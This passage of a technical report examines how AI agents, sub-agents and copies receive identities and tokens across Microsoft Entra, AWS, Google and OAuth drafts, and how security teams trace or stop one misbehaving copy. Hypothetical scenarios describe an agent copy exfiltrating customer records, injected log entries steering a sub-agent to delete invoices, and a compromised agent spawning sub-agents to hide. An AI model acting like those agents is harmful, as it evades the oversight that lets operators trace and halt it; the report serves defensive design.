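The limit matters most for temporary identities, which Entra supports. An orchestrator can create an identity for a single interaction and delete it when the session ends, though Microsoft warns that creating one adds an unpredictable delay. Microsoft keeps a deleted identity for 30 days so that it can be restored, and it still counts toward the limit of 250 during that time. A platform that relied on this automatic clean-up could create only about eight temporary identities a day under each blueprint. If each of the six instances in Ines's job had its own temporary identity, the company could run 41 such jobs a month.

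An administrator can avoid the wait by permanently deleting the identities, but then nobody can restore them. Microsoft doesn't recommend large numbers of temporary identities. It considers a separate identity for every meeting or document impractical at high volume, and suggests that agents share an identity while the application keeps track of sessions. The application's developers then have to tell the sessions apart themselves.

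When an administrator deletes a blueprint, Entra deletes its agent identities in the background, sometimes hours or days later. To undo the deletion after that, the administrator has to restore each agent identity individually. Some agents also have user accounts, and Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to these. According to its deletion guide, Entra deletes them along with the agents, but according to its FAQ, they stay in the system, unable to log in, until somebody removes them manually. A company that retires an agent with a mailbox may want to check whether its user account was deleted.

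AWS lets customers delete workload identities, but its guide to the directory doesn't cover what happens to tokens the agent already holds. Google ties an identity to its agent's lifecycle, so the identity presumably ends when the customer deletes the deployed agent.

### Ten copies, one of them misbehaving

Suppose ten copies of Ines's coding assistant are running, and one starts sending customer records to an outside address. The security team needs to identify that copy and would like to stop it without interrupting the other nine.

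An Entra token names the agent identity and its blueprint. None of the token fields that Microsoft lists for agents identifies a copy or a session. Each token does have a unique number, which offers a partial workaround. Microsoft describes how an investigator can use these numbers to match a login with later calls to Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's mail, files and other Microsoft data. If each of the ten copies requested its own token, the investigator could sort the calls into ten groups and see which group contained the theft, but would still need the platform's own records to match that group to a running process. If the copies shared a token, the investigator couldn't use its number to tell their calls apart.

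The smallest thing an administrator can disable in Entra is one agent identity, and disabling it stops all ten copies from getting new tokens. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* also gives two broader options, disabling the blueprint or blocking every agent in the company. The guide doesn't cover tokens the copies already hold, and Microsoft's sample token for an agent working on its own is valid for just over eight hours. A sponsor can also disable an agent, but only an owner or administrator can turn it back on, according to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), an AI-written summary of a change to Microsoft's documentation. That seems sensible, since a sponsor who panics can interrupt an agent's work but can't restart a dangerous agent.

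If each copy has its own session on AWS, an administrator can end just one copy's session without changing the identity the copies share. The command, documented in AWS's *StopRuntimeSession*, requires the agent's name and the session's ID.

Finding the right session is harder. On AWS, when an agent isn't acting for a user, it requests an identity token through *get_workload_access_token*, and the request contains only the workload's name. When the agent is acting for a user, AWS also takes the user into account and lets only that combination of agent and user retrieve the credentials stored for them. Ten copies could therefore be told apart by user if each worked for a different person, but not if they all worked for Ines.

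*Runaway Agent Issue*, a customer's bug report, describes an agent that ran in a loop for about 58 minutes and cost $72.67 because an error message kept returning to it as a new instruction. The customer found no command for listing running sessions and claims that the stop command failed to end the program. The report is unconfirmed, but AWS's table of rate limits supports the first complaint. It includes commands for listing agents, their versions and their endpoints, but none for listing running sessions. The second complaint conflicts with AWS's statement that ending a session destroys the whole virtual machine.

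On Google's service, an administrator can write a rule that denies the deployed agent access, which would affect all ten copies. If the copies use outside applications on behalf of users, the administrator can also revoke the access those users have delegated. Google Cloud attributes that access to the agent's identity, so the identity alone wouldn't distinguish two copies acting for the same person. Google also binds tokens to the agent's certificate, but that doesn't help here because the misbehaving copy is running where it is supposed to run.

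| | Microsoft Entra Agent ID | AWS AgentCore | Google Cloud agent identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the record points to | The agent identity and its blueprint | The workload, plus the user if there is one | The deployed agent |
| Whether that name separates the ten copies | No, though token numbers may help | No, though each session has its own ID | No |
| Smallest thing to disable | One agent identity, which affects all ten copies | One session, if each copy has its own | The deployed agent's access, or access that users have delegated |
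| Tokens the copies already hold | Unsaid in the guide to disabling agents | Unsaid in the guide to the identity directory | Usable only with the agent's certificate |

AWS does better on this test because it runs the agent and can stop a copy without using its identity system. Whoever controls the machines can usually end one process, whatever name is in the token. But stopping a session ends a single copy only if that copy is the only one in the session. If A started its three sub-agents inside its own virtual machine, stopping the session would end all four agents.

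### Estonia and China

Two governments announced plans for agent identity in June 2026. In a statement of 17 June, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), the Estonian Government backed a proposal for "AI ID codes". These would let agents act for people, companies or other organizations within defined limits, and let others check and audit what the agents did.

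The Estonian plan attaches identity to an agent acting for somebody. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) gives examples of limits on what an agent may do, such as only viewing data, preparing a document, or spending up to a certain amount. The plan is partly meant to protect users. The prime minister's office wants to keep people from having to give an assistant access to all their rights, services and data (Euronews, 2026).

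A spending limit, like a limit on queries, works better if the code identifies a deployment, because ten copies with their own codes could each spend the full amount. Prime Minister Kristen Michal's comparison with a personal identification code also suggests a long-lasting code. But Estonian investigators couldn't tell from a deployment code alone which of ten copies acted, so auditing would need a second record. The plan is at an early stage, and DigiconAsia (2026) lists enforcement, liability and timing among the unresolved issues.

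China has published more technical detail, but as non-binding guidance. On 26 June its national standards body announced seven documents on connecting agents, GB/Z 185-2026, which introduce Agent Interconnection Protocols. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the series is meant to address agents' inability to work with one another, weak traceability and identity management, and the high cost of innovation.

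Here identity attaches to an agent as one end of a connection. That agent could be a deployment with many copies behind it, just as one web address can lead to hundreds of servers. This identity would be enough for another company's agent to find the right service and send it a request. Tracing a harmful reply to the copy that sent it would require another identifier, either in the protocol or in the records of the company that runs the agent.

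### Whether one provider can see every step

Each of the three commercial services depends on a single provider to issue the identity and keep the register, but not all of them need that provider to run the agent. Microsoft publishes instructions for using Entra identities with agents hosted on AWS, Google Cloud and n8n, a tool for automating work. AWS lets customers use its identities for agents they host themselves. Google's scheme ties identity to hosting most closely, since the identity is the address of the place where Google hosts the agent.

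When one company both issues the identity and runs the agent, it can in principle connect a token request to the session that made it. But once the agent calls an outside service, the company would need that service's records to see what happened to the data.

Entra also separates one customer's agents from another's. An agent identity works only within the company that created it, so a vendor with 50 customers needs at least 50 agent identities, even if they all come from one blueprint. This limits the damage if one goes wrong, but it also means a customer that discovers an attack can't tell from its own logs whether the vendor's other customers were attacked too, which was one of the gaps in McGuinness's example.

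The Chinese protocols are for agents on different platforms, where no single provider is likely to have the whole record. This can also happen with existing products. If Ines's assistant ran on AWS with an Entra identity, Microsoft would record the token request and AWS would record the session. Somebody would have to match the two records to find out that A1 changed the invoice.

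## How does an agent that lives for minutes get and renew a credential?

An instance that will run for four minutes can't wait for an administrator to approve it, and a company that starts thousands of instances a day shouldn't put the same long-lived password in all of them. The company can instead give each new instance a short-lived signed statement of what it is, which the instance exchanges for an access token. An administrator sets this up once, and software then handles every new instance.

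### From a new process to an accepted request

Suppose Ines's log searcher needs records from a logging service that another company runs. Her company has already registered the coding assistant as an OAuth client and listed the attesters that may vouch for its instances, as McGuinness proposes in *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (2026). The rest happens each time an instance starts:

1. The platform starts the log searcher.
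2. The log searcher creates a private key and a public key, and sends the public key to the attester.
3. The attester checks the process and signs a statement. It contains the instance's name, the client it belongs to, an expiry time and a fingerprint of the public key, which is a short code computed from the key.
4. The log searcher sends the statement to the authorization server, along with evidence of the permission it is using and a message signed with its private key.
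5. The authorization server checks that the client listed this attester, that the statement names the right client and is still valid, and that the signature matches the fingerprint. It then issues an access token bound to the same key.
6. The log searcher sends the token to the logging service with a newly signed message. The service checks the token and the signature before it answers.

DPoP, an OAuth standard from 2023, defines the signed message that goes with each request.

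The logging service may have customers on hundreds of platforms. With an authorization server, it can trust that one server instead of every platform's attester. The authorization server also has a record of what Ines approved, which the attester may lack.

The checks stop a thief who copies the statement from using it without the private key. They also stop an intruder who controls one product's instance from using its statement to pose as another product, because the client named in the statement must match the client in the request. This matching check matters when several products share an attester.

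A compromised instance might try to avoid all this by leaving out the statement and asking for an ordinary token that names only the client. McGuinness's July profile for AI agents requires the authorization server to refuse such requests from any client that has signed up to the profile. The server can make exceptions, for example for the platform's own management software, and separate rules apply to renewals.

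### How SPIRE checks a program before naming it

SPIRE is open-source software that can do the attester's check. It implements SPIFFE, the naming standard that Google's agent identities use. An administrator enters rules into a SPIRE server, and each rule lists the conditions a program must meet to receive a particular name, such as running from a certain container image or under a certain user account.

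A SPIRE helper also runs on every machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it is not an AI agent.) When the helper starts, it proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider. A program that needs a name then contacts the helper through a channel inside the machine. The program doesn't send a password, because the helper finds out from the operating system which process is at the other end, looks up that process's properties and compares them with the rules. If they match, the helper gives the program a short-lived credential containing its name, and replaces the credential before it expires.

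This solves an old problem with passwords, where a program often needs one secret before it can safely ask for another. But SPIRE's rules usually describe a type of program, so ten copies of Ines's assistant with the same image and account would meet the same conditions and receive the same name, unless the platform had a separate rule for each. SPIRE therefore usually names the deployment, as the commercial services do.

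McGuinness recommends adding an adapter, a service that accepts a SPIFFE or similar credential and turns it into a statement about one instance for use in OAuth. The adapter would still need a way to tell the ten copies apart, perhaps by using the platform's records.

The OAuth group has adopted another draft, which lets a program log in as an OAuth client with its SPIFFE credential instead of a stored secret. As McGuinness describes it, the authorization server checks the SPIFFE name but doesn't put it in the access token, so the logging service would receive the coding assistant's client identifier and nothing about the copy. A platform can use both drafts together, sometimes presenting the same SPIFFE credential for both purposes.

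### A five-minute statement and a thirty-minute token

In McGuinness's example, Alice asks an AI assistant to sort the issues in her project tracker. The assistant reaches the tracker through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data. The platform starts an instance called sess-9f2c and supplies its key, instead of letting the instance create one. The platform's attester then signs a statement valid for 300 seconds.

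| Field in the statement | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | The platform's attester | Shows whose signature to check and whether the client listed that attester |
| `agent_instance_id` and `sub` | A web address ending in sess-9f2c | Name the instance; the server rejects the statement if the two differ |
| `sub_profile` | AI agent | Lets services apply special rules to agents |
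| `client_id` | The assistant | Prevents use under another product's name |
| `aud` | The authorization server | Prevents use at a different server |
| `agent_platform` | Version 5 of the orchestrator | Supports rules about the software running the agent |
| `agent_model` | A model called atlas, version 7.3 | Supports rules about the model |
| `iat` and `exp` | Two times, 300 seconds apart | Limit how long the statement is usable |
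| `jti` | A unique code | Lets the server refuse a statement it has already accepted |
| `cnf` | The key's fingerprint | Ties the statement to the key |

The authorization server issues an access token five seconds after the attester signs the statement. The token lasts for 1,800 seconds and allows the agent to read projects and change issues. It names Alice as the person whose authority the agent is using, and sess-9f2c as the instance acting for her. If no person were involved, as with an agent that reconciles accounts every night, the instance's name would take Alice's place.

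The tracker can use these details to apply more precise rules. In the example, it requires human confirmation before an agent does anything destructive, and it accepts changes to issues only from version 7 or later of the model. It can also slow down sess-9f2c without affecting the platform's other agents. The server passes on the model's name but not the platform's version. McGuinness recommends sharing such details selectively because they reveal which technology a company uses and how often it upgrades.

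The token expires about 25 minutes after the statement does. The statement's short life limits how long somebody could use it to get a token, but not how long the token works. If Ines's log searcher received a token with the same lifetime and finished in four minutes, the token would remain valid for roughly another 26. The platform can reduce the risk by deleting the private key when the instance ends, and the authorization server can issue tokens that expire sooner for short jobs.

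### Renewal with old information

An agent that works all afternoon must replace its access token several times. It can use a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that a client exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. In McGuinness's profile, a refresh token works only with the key the instance held when it received the token, so an instance that gets a new key after moving to another machine must get tokens another way.

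The instance can send a new statement when it renews, but the profile doesn't require one. If it sends one, the statement must come from the same attester and name the same instance. If it sends none, the server copies the details from the original statement into the new token. Suppose the platform switches sess-9f2c from atlas 7.3 to an older model at two o'clock. The profile calls for the attester to issue a new statement before the instance gets more tokens, but a server that doesn't request the statement won't detect it if the attester fails to issue one. At four o'clock the tracker could still be receiving tokens that name atlas 7.3 and letting the agent change issues.

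McGuinness recommends that anyone who relies on up-to-date details require a new statement at every renewal. That wouldn't add much work for the attester, which would sign about one statement every two seconds if 1,000 instances were always running and each renewed every 30 minutes.

The profile also lets platforms put the same details into the longer-lived statements defined by *OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, 2026), another draft that the OAuth group has adopted. Some attesters let those statements last for hours or days. The instance still signs a new message each time it asks for a token, but McGuinness points out that this proves only that it still has the key, and the attester may have stopped vouching for the instance hours earlier.

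### Why a key is not a name

McGuinness argues in his essay on client instances that to identify an instance, a service needs more than the instance's own key, because any program can create a key pair. Suppose an intruder on the company's network creates one and uses a stolen approval to get a token bound to it. Every request the intruder signs will then pass the signature check, which shows only that the same key signed each request. Nobody the logging service trusts has connected that key to a genuine copy of the coding assistant.

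The key's fingerprint doesn't help much in an investigation either. Investigators can't match it to an instance without a table of which instance had which key, and McGuinness says no such table exists for short-lived programs that create new keys whenever they start. A company also needs to work out which key a compromised instance held before it can block that key.

A certificate from SPIRE fills some of these gaps, because it links a key to a name and is signed by a trusted issuer. But if the program uses the certificate only to secure its connection, another service that later receives just the token won't receive the name.

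In the July profile, McGuinness forbids platforms from computing an instance's name from its key, even though this would save the attester from assigning names. His reason is that systems need to replace their keys, as the OAuth group had already discussed. In his example, the platform moves sess-9f2c to another machine partway through the job and gives it a new key. If its name came from the key, the log would show two agents with no obvious connection, and a runaway instance that had nearly reached its request limit would have its count reset to zero. With an assigned name, the same record and request count continue after the key changes. Services can still see the key's fingerprint, because the token contains it separately.

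An assigned name is only as reliable as the attester that assigned it, whereas anyone with the public key can check a name computed from that key. McGuinness says the adopted attestation draft distinguishes instances only by their keys, so the OAuth group hasn't settled on his approach.

### Who vouches for the instance

McGuinness describes three strengths of attestation, which depend on who signs the statement and what evidence they have.

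The platform can vouch for its own instances by having its control plane, the software that starts and supervises agents, sign statements based on its records. This helps if one instance misbehaves and the control plane is still sound, because the instance can't change its own name. The signed statements give a customer little protection against a platform that is dishonest or keeps poor records. McGuinness says services must not treat a platform's claim about its model as independently verified.

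Hardware evidence is harder for a platform to fake. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a report about what is running there. The attester can include this report in its statement, and the authorization server can consider it before issuing a token. The report can support a claim about the program and where it runs, but it can't show whether the agent has just read a bug report containing malicious instructions. The authorization server doesn't forward the full hardware report to other services.

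An independent party can also sign. For example, Ines's company could attest the agents it runs on a vendor's platform, which would add a signer whose interests are separate from the vendor's. But the company needs a way to find out what is running on the vendor's machines, because its signature adds little if it only copies the vendor's list of instances. An independent signature backed by hardware evidence would be more convincing than either alone.

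The token has no standard field for the strength of attestation. McGuinness deliberately left one out because the authorization server decides how far to trust an attester, and a standard field could make that judgment look like a verified fact. A service that needs to know the strength has to agree on its own label with the authorization server.

The authorization server also has to decide which attesters to accept. Some clients publish their own registration details on the web, including a list of attesters that may vouch for them. McGuinness says the server should check that list against its own policy before honoring it, and he expects servers to keep lists of well-known attesters. That is sensible, but new agent platforms could find it harder to get their instances accepted.

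### Agents on personal computers

If Ines runs the coding assistant on her laptop, the platform doesn't control the machine. In McGuinness's design, the assistant creates its own key and logs in to the platform, usually with Ines's account. The platform then signs a statement that connects the key to that session.

That statement proves much less than one about a program in the platform's own data center. It shows that somebody logged in to Ines's account and received a session for that key, but not that her laptop is free of malware or that the assistant is unmodified. Anyone who steals her login could get statements for agents that appear to be hers. A program that copies the key and a current statement from the laptop could act as the instance until they expire.

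McGuinness recommends keeping the key in the laptop's hardware-protected storage where possible and giving local agents short-lived statements. He also recommends limiting how many statements each account can request, and logging them as carefully as access tokens. Hardware storage makes the key harder to copy, but malware that controls the assistant could still make the assistant sign requests while the laptop is on.

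### What an authorization server cannot detect

An attester can put a valid signature on a statement that is wrong. McGuinness gives the example of an attester that uses one name for a whole pool of instances. Every signature passes verification, but all the copies look like a single agent in the log. If a security team blocks that name, it blocks the whole pool.

An attester might also give a new instance the name of one that has ended. An investigator who searches for that name would then find the two agents' records mixed, and a block meant for the first agent could stop the second.

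An authorization server can't tell from the statements alone whether several copies are using one name. If a name appears with several keys, copies may be sharing it, but an instance that gets a new key after moving produces the same pattern, and a pool of copies that share one key doesn't. McGuinness advises clients to list only attesters whose practices they have audited.

The attester also decides what counts as an AI agent. The profile has no test to distinguish an agent from an ordinary script, so a service that applies stricter rules to agents depends on the attester to label them honestly.

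### A permanent register or a broker

A company could keep a permanent record of every instance, each with its own credential, or run a broker to issue credentials that expire automatically. In the design above, the attester and authorization server act as the broker. Administrators are familiar with permanent registers, and an auditor can look up any entry. But a register soon fills with entries for agents that have ended, as McGuinness's estimate showed, and if each entry had a lasting password, someone would have to cancel it when its agent ended.

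A credential issued by a broker stops working even if nobody remembers to revoke it. But the broker has to be almost always available, as Novak pointed out, whereas an agent that already has a lasting password can keep working without the broker.

A system with a broker still needs records. McGuinness wants investigators to be able to take a name such as sess-9f2c to the attester and find out which session it belonged to. The attester can do that only if, after the instance ends, it still has a record linking the name to the session.

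A broker will probably have more trouble with bursts of new agents than with average load. Even the roughly 26 million new identities a year in Artis's corrected example average less than one a second, but agents often start in bursts. If a job starts 1,000 sub-agents at once and the broker can issue 20 credentials a second, the last sub-agent waits 50 seconds. That delay hardly matters to an agent that runs all day, but it adds more than 40% to the time for a two-minute task.

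McGuinness's profile doesn't include issuance times. A platform that plans to use a broker should test it with the largest burst it expects, and measure the time from the start of the instance to the first accepted request, because signing a statement is only part of the delay.

### Where the drafts stand in November 2026

The July profile depends on the Client Instance Assertion draft for many of its rules, including how to bind keys and handle refresh tokens. McGuinness last updated that draft on 24 June 2026 and has since replaced it with *draft-mcguinness-oauth-client-instance-id*.

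The new name may mean the design has changed. The June draft put the instance's name in the existing field for actors to avoid adding a new instance identifier to OAuth messages. In his essay, McGuinness argued that a separate field would require authorization servers, logging tools and policy software to support a second way of recording the same thing. He acknowledged that developers would find a field labeled "instance" easier to understand. The draft's name alone isn't enough to tell whether he has changed his mind.

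The OAuth group has given more attention to other work. According to the IETF's minutes, the group's chair, Rifaat Shekh-Yusef, said in June that documents it had already adopted would take priority over new agent drafts. He also said he wanted to see people willing to implement and deploy a proposal. The slides the IETF (2026) lists for the group's July sessions include presentations on SPIFFE client authentication and attestation-based client authentication, but none with the client instance draft in its title.

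Flanagan reports no decision on client identifiers from the November discussion in San Francisco. Just before the meeting, on 6 November, new drafts on "Agent Passports" and "Proof-of-Intent" were announced on the IETF mailing list (IETF, 2026). A day earlier, Dick Hardt had written to the list about an OpenID Foundation working group for AAuth, a protocol he is developing because he thinks OAuth lacks the right foundation for agents. In June he told the OAuth group that AAuth had three deployments and four more on the way, according to the IETF's minutes.

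Companies can start before all of this is settled. DPoP is a finished standard, and SPIRE is available now. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the existing-standards draft that Kasselman presented to WIMSE, has authors at AWS, OpenAI and Okta, among other companies. If Ines's company controls the platform, the authorization server and the database, it can already add its own instance names to its tokens. The outside logging service would also have to recognize those names and trust whoever assigned them, which currently requires a private agreement between the two companies.

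## Does a sub-agent get its own identity or act under its parent's?

When the platform starts a log searcher for Ines, it can either give the new agent its own key and signed statement or let it use A's access token. The choice affects how much damage the log searcher can do and whether the service that receives its requests can tell it apart from A.

### Four ways to give a sub-agent access

Suppose the logs are in a company database that also holds invoices. A has a one-hour token that lets it read logs and change invoices on Ines's behalf, but the log searcher only needs to read logs.

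| | A's own token | A narrower token in A's name | Its own name, with A recorded | Its own name, with no link to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the database sees | A | A, with fewer permissions | The log searcher, started by A, for Ines | The log searcher |
| What the database can limit | A and its sub-agents together | What each token allows | The log searcher alone | The log searcher alone |
| What the company loses | Any record in the database of which agent acted, and any difference in permissions | Any record in the database of which agent acted | Some privacy, and the time an extra token request takes | The connection to A and Ines |

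Sharing A's token takes no extra work, but it lets the log searcher change invoices. It also weakens key binding. If the token works only with A's key, the platform has to share that key with the log searcher or use it to sign the log searcher's requests. A valid signature then no longer shows which of the two agents made a request.

A narrower token solves the permissions problem. A malicious log entry could still mislead the log searcher, but the log searcher couldn't change an invoice. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from January 2020, lets a client trade one token for another. If the client sends only its existing token, with nothing to identify a new actor, the standard calls the result impersonation, because the new token doesn't show that somebody else is using it. An investigator might guess that a read-only query came from the log searcher, but couldn't tell which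 one if A had started five.

If the log searcher had its own name and no link to A, it would have its own permissions. Suppose it may read payroll logs, because the payroll team uses it too, but Ines may not. Ines asks A about payroll, A asks the log searcher, and the database returns the logs because it checks only the log searcher's permissions. This is a version of the "confused deputy" problem, in which a program uses its legitimate access for somebody who isn't entitled to it. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) contrasts it with an over-privileged deputy, an agent that inherits all of its user's access, so that anyone who takes over the agent gains that access too. Sharing A's token creates a similar problem, but someone who took over the log searcher would gain only the access that A's token allows.

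Leaving out the link can protect privacy. In the earlier example, the hotel and the pharmacy could connect Alice's purchases because both tokens named the planner that had started the sub-agents. But if the database has to determine whose permissions apply, the log searcher's token needs to record at least the person the log searcher is working for.

### The token for sess-a114

Token Exchange records delegation in a field called `act`, short for actor, which identifies the party using somebody else's authority. If that party got the authority from an earlier actor, the earlier actor's `act` entry goes inside the new one, and so on back to the first actor.

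McGuinness applies this to sub-agents in his July 2026 draft, continuing the example of Alice's project tracker. Her instance, sess-9f2c, runs on atlas 7.3 and may read projects and change issues. When it needs a summary of a long discussion, the platform starts a sub-agent, sess-a114, on a smaller model called scout 2.0. The sub-agent gets its own key and its own signed statement from the attester.

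The sub-agent sends the authorization server its parent's access token along with its own statement. The server checks both and issues a new token. Without the issuer, the intended recipient and the full web addresses, it looks like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "client_id": "assistant",
  "scope": "projects.read",
  "cnf": "fingerprint of sess-a114's key",
  "act": {
    "sub": "sess-a114",
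    "agent_model": "scout 2.0",
    "act": {
      "sub": "sess-9f2c"
    }
  }
}
```

The `sub` at the top is Alice, whose authority both agents are using. The outer `act` is the agent making the request, and the inner one is the agent that started it. If sess-a114 started a sub-agent, that agent's entry would enclose both. The `scope` line shows that sess-a114 can read projects but, unlike its parent, can't change issues. The inner entry doesn't include the parent's model, so anyone who suspected that atlas 7.3 had produced bad instructions would have to check the records of sess-9f2c for the model.

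When deciding whether to allow a request, the tracker may consider Alice, the permissions and sess-a114, but not sess-9f2c. In the IETF standard, earlier actors are "informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions". If the tracker had blocked sess-9f2c for making too many changes, it couldn't refuse sess-a114 for that reason, even though the token names sess-9f2c.

The authorization server can intervene earlier. When sess-a114 submits its parent's token, sess-9f2c is still the current actor in that token, so the server can refuse the exchange because of sess-9f2c. One generation later, the submitted token lists sess-9f2c only as a past actor.

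Token Exchange also has a `may_act` field, which names a party allowed to become the actor. That works for a service the company already knows, but sess-a114 didn't exist when Alice approved the assistant, so nobody could have listed it by name. McGuinness adds no separate permission for starting sub-agents and lets the authorization server decide which exchanges to allow.

### Asserted and attested parents

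*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Token Exchange permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving or checking the path from one exchange to the next. An authorization server could accept a platform's unverified claim that A started the log searcher and write A into the token. If a bug or an intruder made the platform give the wrong name, the token would contain that name and still have a valid signature.

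In McGuinness's profile, the authorization server may add an agent to the chain only if that agent has presented evidence from its attester. The parent, sess-9f2c, did this to get its own token. When the sub-agent, sess-a114, later submits that token, the server copies the parent's name from it, so the sub-agent can't choose what goes in that field.

This is also why a compromised agent can't hide by starting others. A sub-agent gets its right to act for Alice from its parent's token, and the parent's name comes with that right. If an intruder took over sess-9f2c and had it start a sub-agent, which then started another, sess-9f2c would appear in both sub-agents' chains.

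However, this only works for agents that get their access through the exchange. If the machine running A has Ines's database password in a settings file, the log searcher could log in with it and appear to be Ines, with no chain. Reece notes that proposals for delegation assume agents have no such alternative. The company has to make that true by keeping other credentials where agents can't reach them.

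An attested chain also doesn't prove that a request was part of the work the parent handed over. McGuinness acknowledges that the same chain can appear in unrelated runs. Suppose hidden instructions in the discussion that sess-a114 is summarizing cause it to start reading all of Alice's other projects. Those requests would have the same chain, key and permissions as the ones needed for the task its parent assigned.

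The tracker also has to trust the authorization server that issued the token to have copied the chain correctly, because Token Exchange doesn't require a separate signature for each step. The tracker checks a signature from sess-a114's key, but any earlier agents' keys in the token are included only as a record. Two unfinished proposals address this. Prasad and colleagues' June 2026 draft distinguishes declared chains from those a service can verify, and allows disclosure of the whole path, part of it or only the current actor. A companion draft by McGuinness covers receipts for earlier steps.

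### Sub-agents inside one process

The log searcher may be little more than a second prompt that A's program sends to the model. In that case, an attester that checks whole processes can't distinguish it from A, as with ordinary workload identity. The platform could give the log searcher its own name and key, since McGuinness's draft allows an instance to be a single task. But A's program would hold both agents' keys, so the two names would be only as reliable as the program's tracking of which agent is acting.

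Separate tokens can still help. Suppose a malicious log entry contains an instruction to delete invoices, and the log searcher's model follows it. The program sends the request with the log searcher's read-only token, and the database rejects it. This protection fails if the log searcher can run commands on the machine and use them to find A's token. To prevent this, the company would have to run the log searcher in a separate process or container, with no access to A's memory and files. The attester could then check that process or container as well.

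### Long chains and chains between companies

Each generation of sub-agents makes the chain longer. In McGuinness's example, the parent's full entry takes a little over 200 characters once encoded, so ten earlier agents would add only around 2,000 characters to each request. Delay is a bigger problem, because each agent needs its parent's token before it can get its own. If an exchange took a fifth of a second, the tenth generation would have waited two seconds for exchanges alone. Under *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), authorization servers enforce a limit on the chain's depth. That is also an individual draft, and its April 2026 version was due to expire on 1 November.

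A chain is also a single line, whereas delegation can branch and merge, as Surapani and colleagues note. Suppose the test writer bases its test on what the log searcher and the code reader found. The test writer's chain would still contain only Ines, A and the test writer. To find out whether a malicious log entry led to a bad test, an investigator would need a record of where the information came from. Surapani and colleagues treat this record as a separate graph from the one for authority.

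Chains between companies are harder to check. In another of McGuinness's examples, one company's planner-agent books a trip for Alice through a second company's hotel tool, which reserves the room in a third company's inventory system. Each company's authorization server issues its own token. The last token lists hotel-tool as the current actor and planner-agent as the earlier one. Each entry also includes the authority responsible for that name, in case two companies both have a "planner-agent". The inventory company has to trust the hotel company's account of how the request began.

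The names of the permissions also change along the way. The planner has permission to "search" for and "book" hotels, but the hotel tool requests permission from the inventory company to "reserve" them. Software can't determine whether "reserve" is narrower than "book" by comparing the words, so the companies have to agree on what each word permits.

According to Reece's August 2026 draft, no widely deployed mechanism lets a company verify such a chain without contacting the company where it began. Verification includes checking that each step only narrowed the permissions. Contacting the original company for every request would slow agents down and stop them working whenever its servers failed. It would also show that company where and when its agents were using their authority. The draft lists requirements for a solution but doesn't propose one. McGuinness's instance profile leaves it to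 companies to agree on how to handle chains between them.

### What Claude Code and Codex do

Two widely used coding agents mostly let sub-agents share their parent's access. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a sub-agent works inside the parent's session but has its own instructions and its own context window (the text the model can see at one time). According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, it inherits the main conversation's permission rules and most of its tools. Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents also gives each sub-agent a fresh context window by default.

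A Claude Code sub-agent can use the session's existing connection to an outside service, so both presumably appear to the service as one caller. A developer can also give a sub-agent its own connection, which opens when the sub-agent starts and closes when it finishes. Ines's company could put a read-only credential in that connection and get much of the benefit of a narrower token. A sub-agent's settings cover its tools, model, permissions and connections, but none gives it an identity that an outside service could verify.

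Developers can restrict a sub-agent without changing any credentials, such as by giving the log searcher only the tools for reading and searching files. But some of the user's choices apply to every agent in the session. If Ines sets the main conversation to skip permission prompts, its sub-agents skip them too, whatever their own settings. If she grants a background sub-agent's request for permission for the rest of the session, the main conversation gets that permission too. She might think she was trusting only the log searcher, because the prompt names the sub-agent that asked.

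Sub-agents in OpenAI's Codex also inherit the session's sandbox policy, which restricts what their commands can reach, according to *Subagents*. If the user changes the sandbox or approval settings during a session, those choices override the settings in the sub-agent's own file, so a log-searching sub-agent that a developer had set to read-only could end up with wider access. Requests for approval show which agent thread they came from. If nobody can answer a request, the action fails and the parent's workflow gets the error.

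Codex sub-agents also inherit the parent's connections to tools unless their files list others, according to *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation*, a blog summary from May (Vaughan, 2026). Developers can give sub-agents nicknames to tell copies apart. By default, Codex allows one level of sub-agents and six open threads, while Claude Code allows three levels and 20 sub-agents at once. Actor chains for either product would therefore be short.

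Some researchers have studied excessive access, but mainly in tools. Surapani and colleagues cite Goel, who identified overprivileged tools as a recurring risk, and Bühler and colleagues, who showed that MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents, often run with broad access to the machine. They also cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. None of these findings shows how much of its parent's access a typical sub-agent needs. A company could estimate this for its own agents by comparing what each sub-agent is allowed to do with what it does over a few weeks.

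### Function call or separate agent

One could argue that a sub-agent is just a function call and needs only a log entry. OpenAI presents sub-agents partly as a way to keep test logs and other noisy output out of the main conversation. On this view, A calls the log searcher and gets a summary back, and programmers don't issue a credential to every function. Ines's company is also responsible for both agents. If the log searcher runs for 40 seconds, a separate identity may not be worth the trouble.

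But a sub-agent chooses its own actions, and may do so after reading text its parent never saw. It may also run on a different model, as sess-a114 does. In Claude Code, the main agent can resume many finished sub-agents with their full history, and in some configurations a sub-agent can outlast the agent that started it. People can use a log entry to help work out what such an agent did, but an outside service can't use it to limit or stop the agent.

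I think the function-call view is right for sub-agents that can't affect anything outside their parent's program, and wrong for those that can.

 

Ines's code reader only reads files and returns text to A, so a log entry is enough. The log searcher queries a database that also holds invoices, so it should have at least a narrower token, and its own name if somebody might need to stop it without stopping A. The test writer needs its own name because it is still running after A ends. Its chain correctly records that A started it, but doesn't record whether A1 or A2 should receive the test.

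## What happens to keys and tokens when an agent is copied?

When the platform forked A at five o'clock, A1 and A2 both started with A's memory of Ines's request. They may also have started with A's private key and tokens, depending on what the platform had saved.

### Three kinds of copy

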